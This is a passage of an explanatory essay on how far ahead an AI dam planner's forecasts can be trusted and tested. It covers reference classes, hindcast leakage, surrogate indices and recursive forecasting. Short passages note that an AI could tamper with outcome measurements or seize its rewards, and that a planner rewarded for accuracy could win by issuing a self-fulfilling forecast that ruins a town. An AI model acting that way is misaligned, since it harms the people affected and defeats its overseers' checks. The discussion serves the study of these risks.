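| Grow by 5% a step (L = 1.05) | about 19 steps |
| Add up in the same direction (L = 1) | 30 steps |
| Are random and mostly cancel (L = 1) | 900 steps |
| Shrink by 5% a step (L = 0.95) | never |

If the simulation runs in monthly steps, the template might become the better choice within two or three years, or it might never do so during the dam's life. The template is most likely to be better for quantities whose growth causes more growth, such as the size of a town, and where the simulation makes a steady error, such as leaving out silt. Simulation is better suited to the water level, because floods and spillways keep correcting it.

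The planner can combine the template's prediction with the rollout's. If their errors are independent and typically 0.3 for the template and 0.6 for the rollout, the best weighted average gives the template 80% of the weight and has a typical error of about 0.27.

However, a template's error tends to grow with the horizon. Similar valleys differ more after fifty years than after five, and in the regression for dams, longer plans had larger overruns. Ansar and colleagues' data also end when a dam opens. The dams in their sample took 8.6 years to build on average, so the study supports outcome templates over about a decade. A reference class for the whole life of a dam would need dams that opened by 1976, and planners who want longer records have to accept older and less similar cases.

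### When the pattern stops holding

Every outcome template assumes that the next case comes from the same population as the earlier ones. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out that physical systems keep changing and that the most important failures may never appear in a fixed set of training data. A reference class has the same weakness. If shrinking glaciers change when a river floods, even a perfect record of twentieth-century dams won't reflect the new timing. A simulation can at least include the melting ice.

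An action without precedent may have no suitable reference class. Ansar and colleagues respond to an objection by the energy researchers Benjamin Sovacool and Christopher Cooper that reference classes may be inaccurate for megaprojects unlike any before them. They reply that this doesn't make the method useless and that their own estimates of overruns are, if anything, too low. That's a fair reply for an unusually large dam, because bigger projects tend to overrun more. But it doesn't help with a new kind of project, where nobody knows which existing class is closest.

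A planner can also exploit a template. In the regression, dams with shorter planned construction times tend to have smaller overruns. If the planner shortens the schedule on paper from ten years to six, the predicted overrun falls by at least 20 percentage points, even though the dam and its site are the same. The correlation is useful for forecasting only when planners write schedules for reasons other than improving the forecast.

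The same difference between predicting an outcome and identifying its cause matters when a planner compares "build" with "don't build". Suppose towns in valleys with dams grew by 40% over fifty years and towns in other valleys by 25%. A planner comparing these two reference classes would attribute 15 percentage points of growth to the dam. But if governments chose valleys where towns would have grown by 35% anyway, the dam added only 5 points, and the planner's estimate is three times the true effect.

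A different comparison might fix this, but more cases of the same kind would not. In a 2007 study of irrigation dams in India, Esther Duflo and Rohini Pande used the steepness of rivers, which affects where engineers can build, to separate the effect of dams from the reasons for building them. They found gains downstream and losses near the dams. Combining both groups of districts in one class would have shown a modest average gain and hidden the losses to people near the dams.

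## How far ahead has the course of societies been predicted?

The dam planner can't wait fifty years to check its predictions, but it can look at how predictions from decades ago turned out. Few people wrote theirs down in a form that anyone can score, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some that can be. He asked people in 1988 and 1997 about the world up to 25 years ahead, and scored their answers in 2022.

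### Bombs and borders

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) describes forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Participants gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Some participants were experts on one of these subjects, and the rest were well-educated generalists.

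The *Brier score* of a forecast is (f − x)², where f is the probability given and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Tetlock and colleagues used two tougher baselines. One always predicts no change, and the other gives every case the actual frequency of such events, which nobody could have known in advance.

| | No change | Actual frequency | Generalists | Experts |
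|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over five years, the experts on nuclear weapons had almost no chance to show any skill, because only one of the 42 cases changed. Over 25 years, they had half the error of the better baseline. They gave an average probability of 72% to the cases that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the generalists. On borders, both groups beat the baselines, but the experts had no advantage over the generalists. They gave the changes that happened within 25 years an average probability of only 37%.

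*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a follow-up by the same team, adopts an explanation from the political scientist Daniel Treisman. To build a nuclear bomb, a country needs the technical means and a strong enough motive, and specialists know what to look for. Borders change for many different reasons, and hardly anyone is an expert on separatists in both Sri Lanka and Canada.

The evidence for long-range skill is weaker than it looks from the number of forecasts. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the experts' success depends on three countries. Two of them count twice because Tetlock asked about them in both years. He also deliberately chose subjects that change slowly.

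The scores are also hard to interpret because history happened only once. In 1997, the nuclear experts gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the other participants gave 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if somebody had. The scores therefore don't show which group estimated the risk better.

Many forecasters also underestimated how risk adds up. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, it has a 41% chance of happening within 25 years. But most forecasters who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave probabilities that were too low for the longer periods.

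Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the errors at 5, 10 and 25 years to see how far the skill might extend. On this curve, border forecasts become no better than always giving a probability of 50% soon after year 50, while the experts' nuclear forecasts still beat that rule after a century. Three points are a weak basis for such a long extrapolation, and the 50% rule is easy to beat for rare events.

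### People, temperatures and prices

For quantities such as population, the record includes more forecasts but fewer probabilities. Luke Muehlhauser of the funder Open Philanthropy, in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, quotes several old forecasts for the year 2000 as examples of precise wording. Here are three of them with the approximate outcomes:

| | Starting value | Forecast for 2000 | Actual |
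|---|---|---|---|
| World population (forecast from 1980) | 4.1 billion in 1975 | 6.35 billion | 6.17 billion |
| Carbon dioxide in the air (1972) | 327 parts per million in 1972 | 380 | 370 |
| Power capacity in the European Economic Community (1967) | 3,700 megawatts, planned for 1970 | 370,000 | 90,000 |

(The last forecast must mean nuclear power, since 3,700 megawatts is far too little for all of the Community's power stations. The outcome is for the same six countries.)

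The carbon dioxide forecast overestimated the increase by about a quarter, compared with 9% for the population forecast, although it looks almost as good. The power forecast was four times too high. Even the population forecast was only slightly more accurate than assuming that growth would continue at about 1.8% a year, which would have given 6.4 billion.

World population has been predictable over longer periods too. In 1958 the United Nations projected 6.28 billion people for 2000, within 2% of the actual figure. Single countries are harder to predict. *Beyond Six Billion*, a review by the US National Research Council in 2000, found that the UN's country projections were off by about 5% on average after five years and 17% after thirty. Errors for different countries partly cancel in the world total, but this doesn't help someone planning for a single valley.

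Climate models have the best record for predicting a change of direction. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with the temperatures observed over the following 16 to 40 years. Unlike the climate emulators described earlier, these models predicted decades that nobody had yet observed.

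Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69, so a typical projection missed by a little under a third of the actual warming. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations, four predicted too much warming and three too little. Predicting no change is an easy baseline to beat once warming is under way, but extending the recent trend would have done even worse when the first of these models appeared, because scientists then thought the world had been cooling for decades.

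Much of the error came from predicting human behavior. The scenario that the climate scientist James Hansen called the most plausible in 1988 overestimated warming by about 54%, partly because greenhouse gases, especially methane and halocarbons, increased more slowly than he assumed. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared how much each model warmed for a given amount of *forcing*, the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other human influences. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

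Energy forecasts depend even more on people's choices. In 2002 Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey reviewed old forecasts of American energy use in 2000 and found that most from the 1970s were too high, some by about a factor of two. Forecasts of solar costs have underestimated how fast they would fall. Rupert Way and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of the yearly fall in the cost of solar power between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, which would have left the cost at 77% of its starting level after ten years. The actual fall was 15% a year, which left it at 20%. Continuing the earlier long-run fall of roughly 10% a year would have left it at 35%, much closer to the outcome.

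Simple rules often predict the cost of technology well. Béla Nagy and colleagues (2013) tested how well six formulas would have predicted the costs of 62 technologies. The most accurate was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. But a planner has to predict production to use it. The law also fails for some technologies, including nuclear power, which became more expensive in several countries as they built more of it.

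### The Limits to Growth

The dam planner needs to predict all these quantities together, because each affects the others. The best-known attempt to do this for the whole world is World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues. It simulates population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources from 1900 to 2100. In its "standard run", which assumes no major change in policy, industrial output and population both peak and then decline during the twenty-first century. Meadows and colleagues presented the runs as general patterns of behaviour, not exact forecasts.

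In 2008 Graham Turner compared three scenarios from *The Limits to Growth* with thirty years of data and found that the standard run fitted best. In 2021 Gaya Herrington used newer data and found that two other scenarios fitted best: one with larger natural resources, which ends in collapse, and one with rapid technical progress, which ends in a milder decline.

These comparisons are much weaker evidence than fifty years of agreement might suggest. Herrington pointed out that the scenarios had only begun to diverge, so the data can't yet be used to choose between them. World3 matches the growth of the early decades, but so would many models that simply continue the trends of 1970. The data can't yet show whether World3 is right about the decline, just as five years of data from a growing town can't show where its population will level off.

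### What makes a quantity predictable

Population and temperature both change slowly because they depend on large stocks that build up over a long time. About half of the world's people in 2000 were over 25, so they were already alive when the population forecast in the table began. The ocean takes decades to warm, and much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries. Power stations and factories also last for decades, which slows changes in emissions.

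Conservation laws help in predicting heat, as they do for the population totals described earlier. Heat that the Earth receives but doesn't radiate back into space has to warm something. A model that accounts for these quantities correctly can be wrong only about the rates, such as births per woman or emissions per year.

Population projections can still have large errors over the life of a dam. Fewer than one in five people alive in 2000 had been born by 1950, so a fifty-year projection depends mostly on births that haven't happened yet. Birth rates can also change quickly. Iranian women had about 6.5 children each in the early 1980s and about two by the early 2000s.

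Nothing similar keeps the price of solar panels steady. A subsidy in one country can start a cycle in which cheaper panels attract more buyers and the increased production lowers costs again. Borders and laws can depend on a single decision. The dam planner therefore has reason to trust a fifty-year forecast of its country's population more than one of the country's electricity price, but it has little reason to trust either for a single valley.

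### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Muehlhauser looked for large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, because believers in long-range forecasting tend to cite a few old predictions that came true, and sceptics a few famous failures. He even commissioned a new study of such forecasts, but found it hard to learn much from any of these sources.

Many of the forecasts are too vague to judge. A 1964 forecast of "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000 could mean a single universal vaccine or several common ones that reach most people. Forecasts with precise numbers can still be ambiguous. Muehlhauser counts as clear a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, but it was right only for new cars, which averaged about 28.5. The average for all cars on the road was about 22.

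Most old forecasts also lack probabilities. Being right half the time is a good record for someone who was 50% sure of each prediction, but a terrible one for someone who was 90% sure. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether the correct predictions were difficult to make. Muehlhauser adds that the original forecasters often had little reason to be accurate, because nobody had arranged to check their predictions. Tetlock's study is such important evidence, despite its size, because it avoids most of these problems.

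### How well AI systems forecast now

AI systems have recently caught up with very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July several models were statistically level with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, on the institute's own test, ForecastBench. The test takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases, such as series of economic statistics (Epoch AI).

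On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang built the winning program in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. Hundreds of entrants answered questions such as how much Brent crude oil would cost, and all the questions resolved within about four months. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

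The claim that AI has matched superforecasters on ForecastBench is disputed. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, human or AI, reliably beat the market prices they were given with the questions. A forecaster can therefore match superforecasters on those questions without knowing more than the market.

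ForecastBench provides little evidence about forecasting over decades, whoever is ahead on it. Earlier in 2026, Good Judgment noted in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the questions resolved so far were mostly those with the shortest horizons. Only people have longer forecasting records, and those are still short. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 predictions from 2022 that resolved by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well.

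Success over a few months shows that a forecaster can find relevant facts, weigh them and give sensible probabilities, skills that long-range forecasting also requires. But Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, points out that some habits may help over short periods and do harm over long ones. For example, "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for predicting next month but may mislead someone predicting 2076. Forecasters also improve by checking their predictions and correcting their methods, which they can't do many times with questions that take decades to resolve.

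Forecasting errors that are hard to detect on short questions can also become large over decades. Suppose a new water law has a 3% chance of passing each year, but a forecaster puts it at 1%. For a four-month question, the correct probability is 1.0% and the forecaster says 0.3%. This error adds only about 0.00005 to the expected Brier score, far too little to notice in a tournament. Over fifty years, the correct probability is 78% and the forecaster says 39%, which adds 0.15.

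Forecasts of fast change can be wrong even a year or two ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, possibly because they start from how often similar things happened in the past. That method usually works well but misses a trend that is speeding up.

### What will happen and what an action changes

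Nearly all of this record consists of forecasts of what will happen, but the dam planner needs to know what building the dam would change. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock and colleagues accept a similar criticism from the political scientist Paul Poast. A government might like to know that Iran has a 30% chance of openly becoming a nuclear power, but knowing how much sanctions would raise or lower that chance would be far more useful.

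One way to get closer is to ask conditional questions, such as how likely high electricity prices are in 2040 if the government builds the dam. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten reports that the experts there expect gradual improvement but still consider AI worse at this than the best people.

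Even a perfect answer to a conditional question can mislead the planner, and so can a comparison of valleys with and without dams. This is because governments tend to build dams when they already expect high electricity prices.

The climate projections come closer to what the planner needs, because they estimate how temperature responds to a particular cause. They also show that a forecast can be accurate even when its estimate of that response is wrong. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection had a skill of 0.91 for the warming up to 2000, one of the best scores of the 17. But Hausfather and colleagues found that its skill was only 0.41 for the warming caused by a given amount of forcing. The model reacted too strongly to carbon dioxide, probably because it ignored the time the ocean takes to warm, and it left out the other greenhouse gases. These two errors nearly cancelled in the forecast,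 but someone using the model to decide how much to cut emissions would have overestimated how much warming each cut prevented.

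## How can a prediction about the 2070s be tested today?

If the planner approves the dam in 2026, engineers can't score its prediction for the dam's last year until 2076. Any earlier test has to substitute something they can already observe for that outcome, and each substitute needs its own assumptions.

### Hindcasts and leakage

In a hindcast, an engineer could give the planner a valley's records up to 1976, have it predict the next fifty years, and compare its prediction with what happened. This measures accuracy over the full horizon. The test assumes that the planner has no information from after 1976, and that the past fifty years resemble the next fifty in the ways that matter.

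A language model usually breaks the first assumption because its training data covers the period it is supposed to predict, a problem researchers call *leakage*. Instructing the model to ignore events after the cutoff doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because language models can't reliably separate earlier knowledge from later knowledge.

Even partial leakage can inflate a score considerably. Suppose a water law passed in 1990, and a forecast using only information available in 1976 would have given it a 40% chance. The squared error is 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that, in general, moving a forecast a share w of the way to the truth leaves (1 − w)² of the error. Leakage therefore improves scores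 most on events that surprised people at the time and that the training text covers well, which are also the events that a test of long-range foresight most needs to include.

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still failed the check because they did better on the earlier questions. Even without leakage, a model has more relevant information about the months just after its cutoff than about later ones, which produces the same pattern. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't distinguish this effect from leakage. An engineer can instead compare the model with a second one that can't have seen the answers, provided that the accuracy of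 both would decline in the same way without leakage. For a hindcast from 1976, the second model's training text would have to end in 1976.

The choice of questions can also give away answers. Suppose an engineer in 2026 collects old questions of the form "Will this dam fail before 2040?" and keeps only those with a known answer. Every answer is then yes, because a dam that still stands could fail before 2040, so its question has no known answer yet. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that the selection of questions gave away at least 3.8% of the answers in one data set and at least 10% in another. Search results can also reveal later information, even when limited to older pages. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, although the date had no strong link to politics until the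 attack on the Capitol in 2021.

*SocietyBench* (2026) tries to prevent models from recalling outcomes by replacing every name and shifting every date. *Hindcast* (2026) replays prediction markets using fixed monthly archives of Reddit posts, and its developers can repeat the test on newer markets whenever a new model appears. Both methods are better suited to months than to decades. If a test covered fifty years of German history, a model could probably recognise the country from the fall of a wall and the reunification that followed, even with the names and dates changed.

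### Models with old training data

A cleaner method is to train a new model only on text from before the cutoff. *DatedGPT* (2026) introduced twelve such models, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. When predicting stock returns from news headlines, models whose training data covered the outcomes had a statistically significant advantage. But even the 2013 cutoff allows a hindcast of only about thirteen years.

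*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. The researchers gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how improbable the wording was according to the model. The improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Part of the curve may reflect unfamiliar language rather than foresight fading with distance. A model whose training text never included the word "transistor" will give a sentence about one a low probability, however predictable the invention was. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found that two of three historical models did significantly better on a commonsense test when it was rewritten in older prose.

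The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. Levine and colleagues found that the model has some information about the Second World War and the division of Germany that their filter had missed. A badly wrong forecast therefore doesn't prove that no later information leaked into a model's training data.

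Luo and colleagues' own model, TypewriterLM, has a cutoff of 1913. In a test, one version could explain and correctly date 0.1% of the events after the cutoff and 6.2% of those before it. The low score on later events suggests very little leakage, though it is partly due to the model's poor recall of earlier events too. Luo and colleagues found that the model had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 from misdated journals. Library records had given every volume of a journal the date of the first.

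Historical models are also weak, because not much old text survives in digital form. TypewriterLM scored 36% on the original commonsense test, where guessing gives 25%, while a smaller modern model scored 66%. If it fails to predict 1963 from 1913, the reason may be that the model is weak rather than that history is unpredictable. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the accuracy of its leak-free models as a conservative lower bound. A dam planner rebuilt from pre-1976 data would also differ from the one that has to decide in 2026.

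### How many fifty-year periods are there?

The 250 years from 1776 to 2026 contain only five separate fifty-year periods. Suppose the planner gives ranges that should contain the true outcome 90% of the time. If they do, the planner still has a 41% chance of missing at least once in five periods. If they contain the outcome only 60% of the time, it has an 8% chance of getting all five right. To show with 95% confidence that the ranges fail less than 10% of the time, an engineer would need 29 periods without a failure, or 1,450 years of records.

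The same wars and fuel prices affect all the valleys, so their errors are correlated and adding more valleys helps less than it would if they were independent. If the errors for any two valleys have a correlation of 0.2, 100 valleys give about as much information on the average error as 5 independent ones (100/(1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 4.8).

Engineers can also make this small record useless as a test by trying too many models on it. If 32 models guess at random on five yes-or-no outcomes, on average one will get all five right, and an engineer who keeps that model will have chosen it because it was lucky.

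### Early results in place of late ones

Doctors often judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink, because survival takes years to measure. Tumour size is then a *surrogate* for survival. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome.

The method combines an experiment, which measures how a treatment changes short-term results, with separate records that show how those results relate to the long-term outcome. For example, suppose that in older valleys each extra 1% of farm income in year 5 was associated with 4 more points on the fifty-year outcome, and each extra 1% of the reservoir lost to silt with 10 fewer. If a new dam raises income by 20% and loses 6% of its reservoir to silt by year 5, its estimated long-term effect is 20 × 4 − 6 × 10 = 20 points.

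The key assumption, *surrogacy*, is that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures. A crack that grows unseen in the dam's foundations for forty years violates this assumption, because the crack changes neither income nor silt in year 5. The method also requires that treatment in the experiment be effectively random once known differences are accounted for, and that early and late results be related in the same way in both data sets. Records from dams of the 1970s may not meet the last condition. Athey and colleagues prove that if surrogacy fails and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data can't rule out any value of the true effect.

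They tested the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. In a randomized trial in Riverside, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. Athey and colleagues set the long-term results from Riverside aside and tried to predict them from its early results, using three other sites to learn how early and late employment were related:

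| Early data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 3 years | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 6 years | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The early effect was large but faded, so simply extending it would have nearly doubled the estimate at 18 months. The index came close at 18 months but was far too low at three months. It took the nine-year results to show which period was long enough. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term outcomes, for use with later programmes of the same kind, but each new entry for dams would take fifty years.

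Most other checks cover much shorter periods. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) used 200 tests of changes to Netflix. The index agreed with the two-month results about 95% of the time on whether an effect was statistically significant, but always predicting "no clear effect" would have been right about 79% of the time. Of the changes the index identified as beneficial, 79% had a significant benefit in the two-month results, and the index identified 65% of the changes that did. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates based on more than a month of data were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months.

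Early and late effects can also have opposite signs. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, who considered such reversals rare. In one case, Facebook removed some quality filters from the feeds of randomly chosen users, who were more active than other users after a month but less active after two years. An operator who stops flushing silt from the reservoir might likewise get more water at first and less later.

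Hidden causes can bias the index too. Fertile soil raises farm income in both year 5 and year 50, so the index may wrongly predict that a dam that raises income only in year 5 will also raise it in year 50. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows how such confounding leads to overestimates. The index can also look more precise than it is, because its margin of error leaves out the chance that the assumptions are wrong.

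The index becomes even less reliable when a planner searches for policies that score highly on it. One of the experts gave the example of a team that learns that users' activity after 7 days predicts their activity after 60. The team could send every user a notification every seven days, which would raise activity at day 7 without the usual effect on activity at day 60. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment.

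Surrogates also come too late to help the planner decide whether to build the dam, because they are measured five years after it is built. The measurements can still improve how the operators run the dam, or inform the decision on the next one.

### Reusing records of old decisions

Records of how people ran dams in the past can help to evaluate a new policy before anyone tries it. The method, *off-policy evaluation*, gives more weight to the histories that the new policy would have made more likely. The weight of a history is the product, over all its steps, of

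(probability of the recorded action under the new policy) / (probability under the old policy)

If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each recorded action, a history's weight is 1.1 after one step, 3.1 after twelve and about 10²⁵ after 600. A single 600-step history with that weight would determine the whole estimate.

Most histories contain a mixture of actions. Suppose the old operators opened the sluices in half of all months, at random, and the new policy would open them in 55%. Each month multiplies a history's weight by 1.1 if the sluices were open and by 0.9 if they were shut. After 600 months, a typical history has a weight of about 0.05, while a few have weights in the hundreds or thousands. The estimate is correct on average but depends on those few histories.

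The usual approximation divides the number of histories by their average squared weight to find how many histories under the new policy they are worth. Here is how many old histories it takes to replace one new one:

| Length of history | New policy opens the sluices 55% of the time | 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 | 15 |
| 5 years | 1.8 | 650,000 |
| 20 years | 11 | about 10²³ |
| 50 years | 390 | about 10⁵⁸ |

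Engineers can cap the largest weights, but this biases the estimate towards the old policy. They can also weight individual states, based on how often each occurs, instead of whole histories, which avoids the long product. This works only if the records include everything that affects what happens next and cover the states that the new policy would lead to.

The decision to build is a single action, so its weight can't explode this way. But nobody knows how likely each government was to build its dam. If governments chose valleys for reasons missing from the records, weighting can't correct for those reasons. Weighting also can't help if the old operators never tried an action that the new policy requires.

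### Forecasting the next forecast

Another proposal is meant to get honest long-range answers from a model that acts only to gain rewards it will receive soon. *Recursive forecasting*, an April 2026 post by Arun from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes an imaginary model that makes excellent forecasts up to a month ahead. Its developers can check those forecasts in time to reward it for accuracy. On longer questions, they reward it for how good the answer looks, so it learns to sound convincing.

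Suppose the developers want to know in August who will win an election on 7 November. Under Arun's scheme, the model makes a chain of forecasts:

- On 7 August, it predicts what it will forecast on 7 September.
- On 7 September, it predicts what it will forecast on 7 October, and the developers score the August answer against this one.
- On 7 October, it predicts the winner, and the developers score the September answer.
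- On 7 November, the result settles the October answer.

Each reward comes within a month, but the last one depends on the election. If the model predicts that its later forecasts will be accurate, its best strategy in August is to predict the winner as accurately as it can. Temporal-difference learning also passes information from later predictions back to earlier ones, but Arun's main aim is to get honest answers from a model that can already forecast well.

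The scheme depends on a sound measurement of the final outcome. Without one, the forecasts could agree with one another on any answer. An AI could also tamper with the measurement, or take control of the rewards before the question resolves, so Arun recommends the method mainly for events well before such a takeover. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) note in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a model may correctly predict what a camera will show even if someone has put a picture in front of the lens. Similarly, if a water gauge settles the dam's last forecast, the chain predicts the gauge's reading, whether or not the gauge still works.

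Bias can also build up along the chain. Suppose the model gains slightly from optimistic answers, enough to raise each forecast 1 percentage point above the expected value of the next one. With fifty yearly forecasts, the last is 1 point too high and the first is 50 points too high, so a true chance of 30% is first forecast as 80%. Arun notes that the bias grows linearly, as in this example, if the reward is the Brier score, but exponentially if it is a logarithmic score.

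Arun expects training to correct such a bias, because every forecast that exceeds the next one loses reward. That seems plausible over many questions, since a fall of a point every year is a clear pattern. But training can't correct an error that all the forecasts share until the outcome reveals it. If the model leaves out silt in 2026 and every year after, each forecast will match the next until the outlets block.

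The post reports no experiment. A first test could compare weekly chains with direct forecasts of the same events, using questions that resolve within a year. Even a clear success would not show whether a fifty-year chain stays reliable when a new model gives the answers every year or two.

### Forecasts that agree with one another

Some forecasting errors are visible before the outcome is known. If a forecaster gives a new water law a 30% chance of passing by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2076, at least one answer is wrong, because a law that passes by 2050 has also passed by 2076. If it gives 60% to "the law passes" and 50% to "the law doesn't pass", the errors in the two answers add up to at least 10 percentage points. Someone could sell the forecaster a bet on each outcome, priced at 60 cents and 50 cents and paying $1 if it wins, and would collect $1.10 but pay out only $1.

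Forecasts should also be consistent over time. New information can move a forecast up or down, but a forecaster that can already tell its forecast will be lower next year should lower it now.

Passing these checks doesn't make a forecast accurate. The forecaster described earlier, who gives a new water law a 1% chance each year when the true chance is 3%, will say 22% for twenty-five years and 39% for fifty. These answers are consistent with each other, but both are far too low.

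The checks are especially weak for a planner that counts outcomes in rollouts. If the law passes by 2050 in 220 of 1,000 rollouts, then it has passed by 2076 in at least those 220. Any probabilities the planner calculates from the same set of rollouts will be consistent, however bad the world model is. The checks are more useful for language models, which answer each question separately and may give inconsistent answers.

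### Predictions that change the outcome

All these tests become harder to interpret if people act on the prediction. Suppose a town below the dam needs bank loans to survive. If the planner announces a 60% chance of survival, the banks lend and the chance is 60%. If it announces 5%, the banks withdraw and the chance is 5%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so the planner can't use calibration to choose between them.

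A planner rewarded for accuracy would score better by choosing the worse one and ruining the town. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first forecast and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the second.

Arun gives an example with several AI companies. A forecasting system predicts that competition will lead most of them to speed up their releases. Each company sees the forecast, decides that waiting is too risky, and speeds up.

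Other predictions lead people to prevent the predicted outcome. If the planner gives the dam a 90% chance of collapse and engineers then repair it, the forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.81, although it may have saved the town. A test that counts this as a failure would teach the planner not to give warnings.

Keeping test forecasts secret prevents both effects, but a planner is useless if nobody sees its forecasts. The planner could instead predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, or give a separate forecast for each response, such as "90% without repairs and 2% with them". With separate forecasts, only the one for the response people choose can be scored.

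If the planner will run the sluices, its predictions should also include its own later decisions. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no intelligent system can be certain what it will conclude until it has deliberated. A planner can still assign probabilities to its later choices, as it does to people's choices.

### The missing comparison

A planner whose forecasts have all come true may still be wrong about what its actions change, because nobody can observe the same valley both with and without the dam. If the valley scores the predicted 900 points with the dam, that result doesn't test the prediction of 780 points without the dam.

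A randomized experiment could test the difference between valleys with and without dams. If the true difference is 120 points and valleys vary with a standard deviation of 200, the experiment would need about 44 valleys in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. It would also have to run for fifty years, and no government is likely to assign dams by lottery.

Smaller experiments are more realistic. Operators could randomly vary when they open the sluices, within safe limits, and engineers could compare the effects on fish and silt with the model's predictions. Engineers could also look for valleys where a government approved a dam and then cancelled it for reasons unrelated to the valley, such as a banking crisis abroad. These valleys make a better comparison than ones where nobody wanted a dam, though the crisis may have affected them in other ways.

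### A validation report by horizon

Engineers who combine these tests should report results separately for each horizon. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) does this for a model of patients' health. Its developers adjusted the predicted probabilities once, using separate data, and then measured how well these matched actual frequencies after rollouts of different lengths. The mismatch generally grew with rollout length, which a single average would have hidden.

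For the dam, the report might contain claims like these, with invented results:

| Horizon | Possible evidence | A claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Live forecasts at many dams, and random changes in sluice timing | The 90% ranges for the water level contained the true level in 1,790 of 2,000 forecasts. |
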